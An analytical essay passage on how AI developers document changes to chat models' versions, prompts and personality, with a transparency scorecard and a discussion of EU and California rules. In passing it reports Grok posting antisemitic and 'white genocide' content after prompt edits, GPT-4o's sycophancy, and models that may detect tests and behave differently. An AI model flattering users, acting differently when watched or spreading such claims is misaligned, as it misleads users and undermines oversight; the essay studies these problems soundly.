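OpenAI's release notes described changes in a model's manner but almost never identified the dated snapshot users were using. Four other developers kept different records. Anthropic kept old snapshots available and published its system prompts, and xAI posted the prompts of its chatbot, Grok, on a public website. Google revised a model card when it replaced a model, and DeepSeek listed each model it served under a single name.

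### Anthropic's snapshots and prompts

On 22 October 2024, Anthropic replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an upgraded model under the same name. Some users called the new one "Claude 3.6" to tell the two apart. Anthropic gave the June and October models separate identifiers, ending in 20240620 and 20241022, so programmers could stay on the June model or compare both models' answers to the same questions. Anthropic also published a model card addendum with test results for the October version, which OpenAI does not appear to have done for any of its six general updates to GPT-4o.

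An addendum and a snapshot both concern the trained model, so neither would show an edit to the system prompt in the Claude apps. Anthropic had begun to document such edits two months earlier, in August 2024, when it published the 12 July system prompts of three Claude models and promised to add later changes (Willison, 2024). Alex Albert, Anthropic's head of developer relations, made the same commitment on X, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic releases AI model system prompts winning praise for transparency*.

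Readers can use the log to date a change in manner exactly. If Claude became firmer with rude users in late November 2025, anyone could connect this with the instruction that Anthropic added on 19 November. They could learn of the instruction without testing the model, but only a test could show how much difference it made.

In mid-2025, Anthropic's *Release Notes* page described its log as the "latest default system prompts being used" in its web and mobile apps. A reader could reasonably have taken this to cover ordinary chats. By November 2026, Anthropic said the log contained only one of several versions of the core prompt. The newer wording is more candid, but it makes a missing entry weaker evidence that nothing changed. Claude Opus 5 became more hesitant for several days in September 2026, and the log showed no new entry for its prompt, but Anthropic could have edited one of the unpublished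 versions.

In 2025, users also discovered instructions that were not in the log. In long conversations, Anthropic's software added reminders to the user's messages, telling Claude among other things to skip flattery and to watch for signs that the user was losing touch with reality. Because these reminders arrived partway through a chat, they could make a friendly Claude noticeably cooler from one reply to the next, and users would have found no explanation in the log. Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, mentions the reminders but doesn't reproduce them.

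Some changes between named models also went undocumented. Claude Opus 4.1 had refused on the web to rate a pseudo-scientific claim about migration, but Scarso and colleagues found in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 rated it without objection. They knew of no public document that recorded the difference. Snapshots make it possible to discover such a change, but only if someone thinks to ask both models the right question.

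Anthropic stopped putting dates in its model identifiers with the Claude 4.6 generation, but Abraham and Bucknall report that each identifier still refers to a fixed snapshot. Google had earlier changed which model a dated identifier referred to, so a date in the name doesn't guarantee a fixed snapshot.

### Google's dated name for a different model

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an experimental model and soon offered a paid preview, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on 4 April that developers could send it up to 2,000 requests a minute, enough for applications with many users.

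On 6 May, Google released a new version, 05-06. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, announced it to developers mainly as an improvement in coding. Near the end of the announcement, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025), he added that the March version "now points to the most recent version (05-06)". Software that asked for the March model by its dated name would now receive the May model.

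Many developers were furious. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a long thread on Google's developer forum, the opening post argued that a company that puts a date in a model's name is promising not to change that version. Some participants replied that Google had reserved the right to change preview models without notice. The opening post had accepted that preview models can change in general, but Google's documentation had not made clear that this included models with dates in their names.

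Another developer would have preferred the old name to stop working, because an error message is easier to diagnose than an application that starts behaving differently. Later in the same thread, a paying customer wrote that he had spent hours looking for a fault in his own code before he saw that the API had returned the name of the May model.

Google disclosed the redirect on the day, naming both versions, and the API identified the model that had actually answered, so the thread's participants were not quite right to call the redirect silent. But the disclosure was easy to miss. Willison (2025) hadn't read to the end of Google's post and rushed out an update to his own software to support the new name, then found that the update was unnecessary.

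Google did not mention any change in the model's manner, so the complaint that the company stayed silent is stronger here. Several people in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* had valued the March model because it disagreed with them. One had disputed an answer and expected the usual apology, but the model held its position and he realised he was wrong. Another, who used Gemini for machine learning research, wrote that the model had lost most of this ability to push back since the May update.

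If they were right, Google had changed a central trait of the model's personality without mentioning it. But the evidence comes from the recollections of people who were already angry, and nobody in the thread measured how often either version disagreed. One participant thought the new version wrote better and followed instructions properly. Reports from people who hadn't heard about the update deserve more weight, since they can't have been looking for a difference. One of them found the Gemini app's answers drastically worse before he learned that the model had changed, but he was complaining about faulty code, not agreeableness.

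It was also difficult to know who had which model. The table shows what users reported in the days after the release.

| What the user selected | Where | Model that answered |
|---|---|---|
| gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 | Gemini API, paid | May version |
| gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25 | Gemini API, free | March version, until Google paused free access |
| gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 | Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for businesses | March version |
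| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini app | May version |

The second row comes from *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), where a user checked the version name in the API's response. The third comes from the longer thread, where a participant sent identical requests to both dated names on Vertex AI, with randomness reduced as far as possible. The answers and their log-probabilities differed, so the two names evidently led to different models there. The same identifier therefore referred to two models at the same time, depending on the Google service. A researcher who published results for "03-25" that month would have had to state the service to identify the model.

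Google later redirected the May version's dated name too. In *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a user complained that the style and level of detail had changed, and someone confirmed in a reply that Google had redirected the name to the final release, gemini-2.5-pro. When Google emailed developers that it would discontinue 05-06 on 19 June, a customer still requesting 03-25 asked why the newer model was being discontinued first. Someone replied that Google had withdrawn 03-25 weeks earlier by redirecting its name, so unless the customer was using Vertex AI, their requests were already going to the newer model.

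### What Google's card added to the announcement

Google did not publish its first card for the original model until April, some weeks after the release. Fortune quoted Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, who suspected from the delay and the missing results that Google had released the model before finishing its safety tests. He also considered that Google might now be withholding results until a model was available to everyone.

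Google documented the May update much faster. Its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 9 May, three days after the release, and compares the two versions side by side. It gives the exact API identifiers that Google used for the capability tests, whereas OpenAI's card for GPT-5 used labels that outsiders could not match to a snapshot.

The card gives scores for both versions on twelve measures. The May version did better on two, both coding tests, and worse on the other ten. Most of the declines were small, such as from 84.0 to 83.0 percent on a set of difficult science questions, and the largest was 3.8 points, on image understanding. Small declines like these could partly be noise, but the announcement described only gains.

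The card contains one measure of the model's manner, the tone of its refusals. Google reported that tone improved by 7.9 percent in the May version and 5.7 percent in the March version, both compared with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also listed tone as a known limitation and said refusals could still sound "preachy". OpenAI made no such admission about manner in its later notes on ChatGPT's default model.

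But refusals are a small part of most people's use. A model could refuse dangerous requests in a neutral tone and agree with everything else a user said, so the card could not settle the dispute about pushing back. Google had run its automated safety tests on both versions, but it limited further testing of the May version to child safety and some hacking skills. It said the March results made it unlikely that the new version would reach the danger thresholds in other areas.

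Google conceded some of the criticism when it released its next version in June. According to *Google releases updated Gemini 2.5 Pro*, an Ars Technica report, Kilpatrick said the new model narrowed the gap on "03-25 regressions". Android Central's *Google upgrades Gemini 2.5 Pro preview model, with a stable release coming* describes improvements in style and structure. Google thus acknowledged something like a known limitation of the May version a month after that version had replaced the one users preferred. According to the forum thread's title, Google formally replied after eight days, but a later participant complained that it still hadn't explained whether developers could rely on dated model names.

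### xAI's prompts on GitHub

In the first half of 2025, edits to a system prompt caused xAI more public trouble than any retraining did. In February, users who asked Grok 3 for its instructions found one to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the edit without asking for approval and that the company had reversed it.

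On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the reply bot's prompt and promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. GitHub suits this purpose because it keeps a dated history of edits and shows the old wording next to the new.

Two months later, the public could follow an edit there as it happened. In early July, xAI added an instruction that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, after Grok had praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic messages, xAI removed the line. The published history seemed to show what had caused the posts and how xAI fixed the problem.

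xAI's own explanation was different. In its apology of 12 July, the company attributed the behaviour to an update in code "upstream" of the reply bot, which had been active for 16 hours and had revived old instructions. Someone who followed only the GitHub files would have found a plausible cause there and could easily have missed the one that xAI blamed. xAI had an interest in describing the fault as a technical accident, and the published instruction may have contributed. Either way, the repository did not contain everything that determined what Grok was told.

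Outsiders also cannot verify that the published files match the prompt in use. Abraham and Bucknall left the content of system prompts out of their measurements because they could not inspect the ones in use. Users can try to make a chatbot reveal its prompt, as people did with Grok in February, but the model may omit or invent parts.

A prompt repository is least useful when the company changes the model itself. During the gradual rollout of Grok 4.1 in November 2025, for example, a reader could not have learned from the prompts on GitHub that some users were already talking to a different model.

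### DeepSeek's list of releases

DeepSeek used the simplest naming system of the four. Programmers could request deepseek-chat from May 2024, and the company put ten documented releases behind that name over nineteen months. It kept a second name, deepseek-coder, for existing software, and in 2024 it upgraded both names to the same model, DeepSeek-V2.5. Programmers who had chosen the coding model could therefore get a general chat model instead.

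An application built on deepseek-chat could change its manner six times a year without its developer changing the code. DeepSeek recorded the releases in its public release notes, so the updates were not strictly silent, and anyone who had written down the date of a test could look up which release had produced the answers. Testers of chatgpt-4o-latest, OpenAI's comparable alias, had only notes that did not name the snapshot.

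If a company's support assistant runs on deepseek-chat and customers start to find it gushing, the company can check DeepSeek's list to see whether the model was replaced that week. But it can't tell from the list whether the new model flatters more, unless the entry describes this or somebody has kept answers from the old one. DeepSeek also published less than the others about how its models behaved. It met none of Abraham and Bucknall's seven criteria for whether companies publish safety evaluations and connect them to particular versions.

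### The Silent Updates Scorecard

These questions come from the Silent Updates Scorecard, which Abraham and Bucknall used to compare nine companies that run their own APIs. Its 29 questions cover version names, changelogs, the relation between chatbot and API, the retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducible answers and whether outsiders may run tests. One author scored all the companies from public documents and ordinary API access. The other audited the evidence behind the scores but did not score the companies independently, so the study does not measure how closely two raters would agree.

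OpenAI came first with 23 of 37 points and Meta last with 8. The average was 16.4.

| Company | Total points (maximum 37) | Criteria met on safety evaluations (maximum 7) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 20 | 5 |
| Google | 18 | 4 |
| xAI | 15 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 15 | 0 |

The total scores are a poor guide to how well a company documents personality changes. Most questions are worth one point, but those answered in days, such as how much notice a company gives before retiring a model, are worth up to three. Questions about model retirement can therefore earn a company 12 of the 37 points, while the changelog section is worth 5. xAI and DeepSeek tie at 15, although their records on safety evaluations are very different.

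Eight of the nine companies had a changelog or release notes, but only two flagged changes relevant to safety. None of the seven that also run a chatbot named the model snapshot it used, and only Mistral included chatbot updates in its changelog for programmers.

Abraham and Bucknall contradict themselves on whether companies' changelogs describe changes in the behaviour of existing models as well as launches. They write that four of the nine companies do so, but give the score as three of nine in the same sentence. Their summary tables omit this question, so the tables don't show which count is right. By either count, most of the companies announced new models more dependably than they described changes to old ones.

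No company gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one in a published evaluation. Anthropic came closest, because it stated in the card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it had run its evaluations on the final released snapshot, which programmers can request by name. But some of the figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, some without safeguards. Users also have to trust Anthropic that the model served under that name is the one it tested.

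Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, offers a stronger guarantee. It identifies each version by a hash, a short code computed from the version's contents, so the code changes if the contents do. According to Abraham and Bucknall, a tester who has noted the hash can later confirm that Replicate is serving exactly the same version. Such a code would have prevented the confusion over Google's 03-25, but it would not have shown whether the May model was more agreeable.

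Independent tests could fill some of the gaps companies leave, but six of the nine companies restrict them in their terms of service. Cohere prohibits benchmarking outright. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI more broadly prohibit using their services to compete with them, which could plausibly cover benchmarking too. Abraham and Bucknall counted any such restriction against a company, so the six include any company whose terms might give researchers reason to worry, whether or not it has stopped a study.

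### Retraining, prompt edits and filters

The companies' records differ mainly in whether they can show that a company retrained a model, edited its prompt, or changed the routing and filters around it.

| Record | New or retrained model | Edited prompt | New routing or filter | How the manner changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed snapshots | Yes, under a new identifier | No | No | Only if someone tests both versions |
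| Published prompts | No | Yes, for the versions published | No | Shows the instruction, not its effect |
| List of releases behind a name | Yes, with a date | No | No | Only if the entry describes it |
| Model card or addendum | Yes, if the company writes one | Rarely | Sometimes, at launch | Only for the traits tested |
| Release notes | If the company mentions it | If the company mentions it | If the company mentions it | In words, usually without figures |

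If Claude starts giving shorter, drier answers in its app and the published prompt has a new instruction to be brief, that instruction is probably the cause. If there is no such instruction, Anthropic may have changed the model, an unpublished prompt or a filter. Running the same questions on a fixed snapshot through the API doesn't show which of these changed, because the API doesn't use the app's prompt and the app may no longer use that snapshot.

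The records are therefore much more useful together than separately. If a company named the snapshot behind its app and logged every prompt, users could rule out two of the most likely causes of a change in a few minutes. Anthropic offered fixed snapshots and published prompts, but it didn't disclose which snapshot was serving the app, and its prompt log was partial. Release notes can cover every kind of change, but they include only what the company decides to mention.

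Where a company records a change matters as well as what it records. Google mentioned the redirect in a blog post for developers, while people who used the Gemini app were more likely to see Google's *Build rich, interactive web apps with an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro*. That post presented the same model as an upgrade for coding, which would hardly have prepared someone who used Gemini to critique their ideas.

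### Cards and names in 2026

Documentation practice had changed in some respects by autumn 2026, most clearly at Anthropic. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked the official documentation of eight developers up to 1 October. In its card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic defined sycophancy as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, and scored it from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and its predecessor, Opus 5, 1.77, each over about 4,000 automated investigations.

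These figures compare an old model and a new one on a trait that users care about. OpenAI's documents on most of its updates lacked such a comparison. The difference of 0.17 is small, and Anthropic ran the test itself. More importantly, Opus 5.5 launched under a new name, so the scores don't show whether Opus 5's manner stayed the same between its launch and its replacement.

Google had changed less. In its cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash, it still assessed tone only in refusals, as it had in May 2025. Wu and colleagues found no general measure of verbal habits in xAI's documentation for Grok 4.7. However, xAI had improved how it handled corrections in its cards. In the Grok 4.1 card, it openly corrected an error in earlier results, whereas OpenAI edited its release notes without marking the edits.

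DeepSeek still used model names that could be switched to a new version, but its documentation listed the release behind each name. In September 2026, deepseek-v4-pro pointed to V4-Pro-0813, a version from August. In May, a user had complained that V4 Pro repeated dialogue and praise after about 500 messages. Wu and colleagues point out that his observations don't apply to the August version, which they could tell only because DeepSeek had dated it.

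Two other Chinese developers handled naming more clearly than Google had in 2025. ByteDance offered a dated snapshot of its Doubao model and a separate "evolving" service, so programmers could tell from the name which one would change. Xiaomi replaced MiMo-V2.6-Pro under the same name three days after its launch because the model was repeating actions when it used other software. Two days later, Xiaomi published a technical post giving the reason and the time of the switch, 6 a.m. Chinese time on 25 September. The post did not cover the model's conversational manner, but a researcher could use it to tell whether every saved answer came from before or after the switch.

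## Should every personality change be documented?

Anthropic published system prompts, DeepSeek dated its releases and Google scored the tone of refusals, but each company decided for itself what to record. A stricter view is that companies owe their users documentation whenever they change a chat model's personality in a way that matters. The argument for such a duty has four premises:

1. A chat model's personality affects its users' decisions and wellbeing.
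2. The provider can know when it changes that personality.
3. Users and auditors cannot reliably find out on their own.
4. Notice helps them respond.

Providers should therefore document material changes to personality when they release them.

The premises are factual, so the conclusion also needs the moral assumption that a company should tell people when it knowingly changes something they rely on, if telling them is easy. Few people would reject this in general. Most would expect a pharmacist to tell a patient about a switch to another brand of a medicine, even if the two brands are nearly identical. People disagree more about whether the premises are true of chat models and how much documentation is worth producing.

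### Typos and emoji

OpenAI accepts that personality can affect people's lives. In May 2025, it wrote that one of its biggest lessons from the sycophancy episode was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen less of a year earlier. How enthusiastic or doubtful a reply sounds may well influence whether someone quits a job.

However, many changes are trivial, and a company that announced all of them would make the important ones harder to notice. The argument partly avoids this problem because it covers only material changes. But someone has to decide which changes are material, and OpenAI misjudged this in April 2025, when it expected an update to be "fairly subtle".

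The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it should be documented. Correcting "recieve" to "receive" in a system prompt almost certainly makes no difference to users. But correcting "do now praise weak work" to "do not praise weak work" changes only one letter and could make the model much less flattering.

Whether to document a change in emoji use is less clear. Most users wouldn't mind the change, but someone who gets a smiling face in a reply about a funeral might, and a business that pastes replies into letters would have to remove the emoji. OpenAI covered such a change in one sentence in January 2025. A company that is unsure whether a change matters might as well document it if one sentence is enough.

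A company could therefore log every deliberate change, including the spelling correction, and announce only those that regular users might notice or that might alter the model's advice. The second condition is necessary because a small increase in flattery can influence people who don't notice it.

### When the company doesn't know the effect

A company can't describe an effect it hasn't discovered, and OpenAI hadn't discovered the full extent of GPT-4o's flattery before the April 2025 release. Kaplan cites a study in which long training on harmless instructions weakened models' resistance to sycophancy. A company that retrains a model to follow instructions better could therefore make it more flattering without intending to or noticing.

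But a company that releases a new version knows when it did so, what it was trying to change, which tests it ran and what its testers thought. On Friday 25 April, OpenAI could have disclosed that its testers had doubts and that it had no test for sycophancy. By Sunday it had learned more and could have amended Friday's note.

The duty to document changes is more reasonable if the company must report what it knows and what it hasn't tested, then add other effects as it finds them. For an accidental change, such as Anthropic's serving faults in August 2025, the duty can begin only when the company discovers the fault.

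### If users notice anyway

Documentation can reveal small personality changes that users might miss. Complaints are an unreliable guide to these changes, and outside testers usually need answers saved from before the update to detect them. Users noticed the GPT-4o updates of August 2024 and April 2025 without much help from documentation, but those changes were unusually conspicuous.

Companies can also restrict testing by contract, as six of the nine in the Silent Updates Scorecard do. Abraham and Bucknall give an example of enforcement from July 2025, when Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access under a clause on competing products. Press reports at the time named benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. The case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university researcher, since OpenAI is a direct competitor.

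Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider. This would make outside testing less risky, but testers would still have to guess when to test and which traits to examine. A dated description of each personality change would give them a specific claim to check.

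### Notices that nobody reads

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI posted a note about its default model roughly every 26 days. If ChatGPT had shown each one as a pop-up, many users would probably have learned to close it without reading it. There is also little direct evidence that notices change what people do. The studies of GPT-4o and GPT-5 measured what models and users wrote, but not whether anyone acted differently after reading a release note.

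Still, a note can help people who never read it, because journalists, programmers and forum moderators read such notes and pass on the news. Other users may look for a note only after ChatGPT starts to sound odd. A company could keep most entries on a public page and reserve messages in the app for larger changes, such as in how readily the model agrees with users.

Documenting a change helps readers most if they can act on it. They might choose another personality setting, write a custom instruction or give the model's praise less weight. Someone who had learned on 25 April that ChatGPT had become more flattering could have asked a blunt friend about their business plan before investing in it.

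### Competitors, manipulation and delay

Even if the four premises are true, documentation could do more harm than good if it gave away too much or delayed repairs. Competitors could learn a lot from published reward signals and their weights. A manipulative user who read that the model gives in after three objections could use that to get their way.

However, users seldom need to know how a company trained its model. They can benefit from knowing that it praises weak plans more often, even without the training details. A warning that the model gives in to pressure does help manipulators, but they could find this out by testing the model, and people who rely on its judgement need the warning more.

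The worry is more serious for safety filters, because people who knew the exact rules could use them to evade the filters. A company could record a new filter's date and purpose but withhold its rules. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, contains a similar compromise. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from the reports they publish, but they must describe and justify each removal, as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies).

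If OpenAI had been required to run tests and publish the results before its Sunday-night prompt edit in April 2025, hundreds of millions of people would have kept the more flattering version for longer. But it could have posted one line that night saying it had added an instruction against flattery, and published results later. A rule could allow later results only for changes that reduce a fault the company names, so that companies couldn't call every update an emergency.

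A limited A/B test is a harder case because telling users about it can spoil the results. Suppose a company with 500 million weekly users tries a warmer personality on 1 percent of them, or five million people. If the company tells them the new version is warmer, some will report warmth because they expect it. If it tells them nothing, they are as uninformed as users after a silent update.

The company could tell both the test group and the comparison group that they may be using a trial version, without naming the trait. The comparison would remain fair because both groups would read the same message. Afterwards, the company could publish the dates, the share of users involved and the trait tested, even if it abandoned the new version. It should ask for consent before any trial that might make people emotionally dependent on the model.

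### Three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to replace the phrase "material change" with three triggers, each of which would create a different obligation:

- **Capability.** An update moves the model's scores on a set of benchmarks past a threshold, significantly changes what it refuses on a fixed set of safety prompts, or gives it a dangerous ability it lacked before. The company must evaluate the model again in full, and regulators may have to reconsider its legal classification.
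- **Behavioural drift.** The model's replies to a large set of prompts shift past a calibrated threshold. The company must update its documentation.
- **Changed component.** The company alters a part of the system around the model, such as the system prompt, a classifier, the router, the available tools or the amount of computing for each answer. It must log the change within a fixed period, whether or not anyone has measured an effect.

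They expect companies to object to the cost, the extra audits and the loss of flexibility. They reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes. They don't claim that AI poses the same risks, so the comparison shows that such rules are workable, but not that a change in a chat model's tone needs as much documentation as a change to an aircraft part.

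Abraham and Bucknall call their numerical thresholds illustrative and leave the calibration to others. They also admit that companies could game any threshold by training a model to do well on the reference prompts while its behaviour drifts elsewhere. Changing the prompts regularly, or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. Kaplan notes that models can often detect tests and may behave differently in ordinary conversations, so even secret prompts may not be enough.

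A company could also stay under a threshold by dividing an update into smaller ones. Suppose the threshold is 5 percentage points and the company makes five updates, each of which increases flattery by 3 points. If it compares each version only with the previous one, it never reaches the threshold, although flattery rises by 15 points in total. If it compares each version with the last one it documented, the second update passes the threshold because flattery has risen by 6 points.

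### The triggers applied to a warmer model

Suppose a company retrains its chat model to sound warmer and adds a system prompt instruction to acknowledge users' feelings. It tests the old and new versions on 1,000 prompts for each trait and uses a threshold of 5 points throughout.

| What the company checks (invented figures) | Before | After | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on capability tests | 84% | 84% | None |
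| Refusals of dangerous requests | 97% | 97% | None |
| Replies that open with reassurance | 12% | 31% | Drift |
| Praise for weak plans | 10% | 16% | Drift |
| Instruction about feelings in the prompt | No | Yes | Changed component |

The company would have to update its documentation and log the new instruction, but not repeat the full evaluation. The increase in praise for weak plans matters most to users, and the company would have missed it if it had measured only the warmth it wanted.

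This result depends on how the company calculates drift. If it averages the changes across eight traits and the other six stayed the same, the average is (19 + 6) / 8, or about 3.1 points, which is below the threshold. Kaplan had the same problem in a preliminary test of seven traits, where the overall score did not change although two traits had clearly shifted. A separate threshold for each trait would catch the warmth update, though a company that tests many traits will also get more false alarms.

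One of the drift measures Abraham and Bucknall suggest might also miss the update. It compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. "That sounds stressful. Call your bank today" and "Call your bank today" give the same advice, so their embeddings could be close even though the first reply is noticeably warmer.

The company could also avoid the component trigger by retraining the model instead of editing the prompt, because Abraham and Bucknall's list covers the parts around the model but not its weights. With its average drift below the threshold, the warmer model would then set off none of the three triggers. Adding new weights to the list would fix this, since every retrained version would get at least a log entry.

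### Choosing a remedy

A company can inform users in several ways, and each supports a different part of the argument.

| Remedy | What users or auditors would get | Premise it mainly serves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated note | The version, the date and the word "warmer" | Users cannot find out alone | The company chooses the description |
| Short addendum | Scores before and after, including praise for weak plans | The provider can know what it changed | Covers only the traits tested |
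| Public prompt log | The new instruction about feelings | Auditors cannot find out alone | Does not show retraining |
| Pinned older version | A way to return to the old model or compare the two | Notice helps people respond | Costs money and preserves old faults |
| Advance notice | Time to save answers and adjust | Notice helps people respond | Can delay repairs |

These remedies do little to establish that personality affects users, although an addendum could help if the company measured effects on people as well as on replies. An addendum is useful mainly because the company has to test the model to write it. OpenAI said in August 2024 that changes in behaviour were hard to describe, but a company needs only a chosen trait and a consistent test to score a model before and after an update.

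The dated note is the remedy that takes the least work, and it is a sensible minimum for every material change. For the warmer model, the company could use about three sentences to give the old and new version names and the date, say that the new version is warmer but praised weak plans in 16 percent of test replies instead of 10, and add that it has not tested whether users come to rely on the model more. An addendum could then describe the test and give the uncertainty, which for this 6-point rise is about 3 points either way if the 1,000 answers are independent.

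A pinned older version, which users can still select after an update, helps both outside testers and people who prefer the old personality. It also reduces the need for advance notice, because testers can collect their baseline after the update. But a company shouldn't keep offering a version that it withdrew as harmful, such as OpenAI's April 2025 model. Advance notice suits planned changes such as the warmer model, where a week's delay would harm nobody, but it is a bad idea for an emergency patch.

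### What the EU code and SB 53 require

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models only from 2 August 2026. The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers the most advanced models. It requires signatories to update a model's safety report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially weakened their case that the model's "systemic risks" are acceptable.

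One example in the chapter is a material change in a model's "propensities" through further training. If a company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment and update the report before release. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless an exception applies. One exception covers models whose capabilities, propensities and access to tools have not changed, so a company that had made its model warmer could not easily rely on that exception. The company might still qualify for another, which covers models that pose no greater risk than an earlier model.

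Warmth could count as a propensity, since the chapter uses the word for "inclinations or tendencies of a model". But the change must also affect systemic risk, which roughly means large-scale harm connected with the abilities of the most advanced models. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* applies a similar limit to companies' related duty to describe how they intend a model to behave. A change in emoji use clearly wouldn't affect systemic risk, and the invented warmth update probably wouldn't either.

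A sharp increase in sycophancy is more debatable. The chapter lists public mental health among the risks companies should consider, and the events of April 2025 gave OpenAI reason to worry about it. The chapter also names harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, but defines it as strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, and unplanned flattery is hard to describe as strategic.

Even if a company had to update its report, users might not see it. The company would give the report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, within five business days of approving the update. It would publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The full report includes the model's system prompt, so regulators could read an instruction about warmth that users never see.

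Under the code's transparency chapter, reproduced in AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), companies update their technical documentation to reflect "relevant changes", including new versions. They keep the old documentation for ten years after the model's release. A personality change would count only if it altered something the documentation already covers. The AI Office can request this documentation, and businesses that build on the model receive the parts meant for them. The chapter encourages companies to consider publishing the documentation but doesn't require it.

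California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ZwillGen, a law firm. It requires developers of frontier models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A large developer could count personality changes as substantial, but the law doesn't require it to.

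The required contents, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, have little to do with a model's manner. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or an attack with a biological weapon. Harm from a flattering chatbot would more likely be spread over many separate conversations. A change of manner alone would therefore almost certainly not require a new report under SB 53, and a company that published one anyway could comply without mentioning the model's tone.
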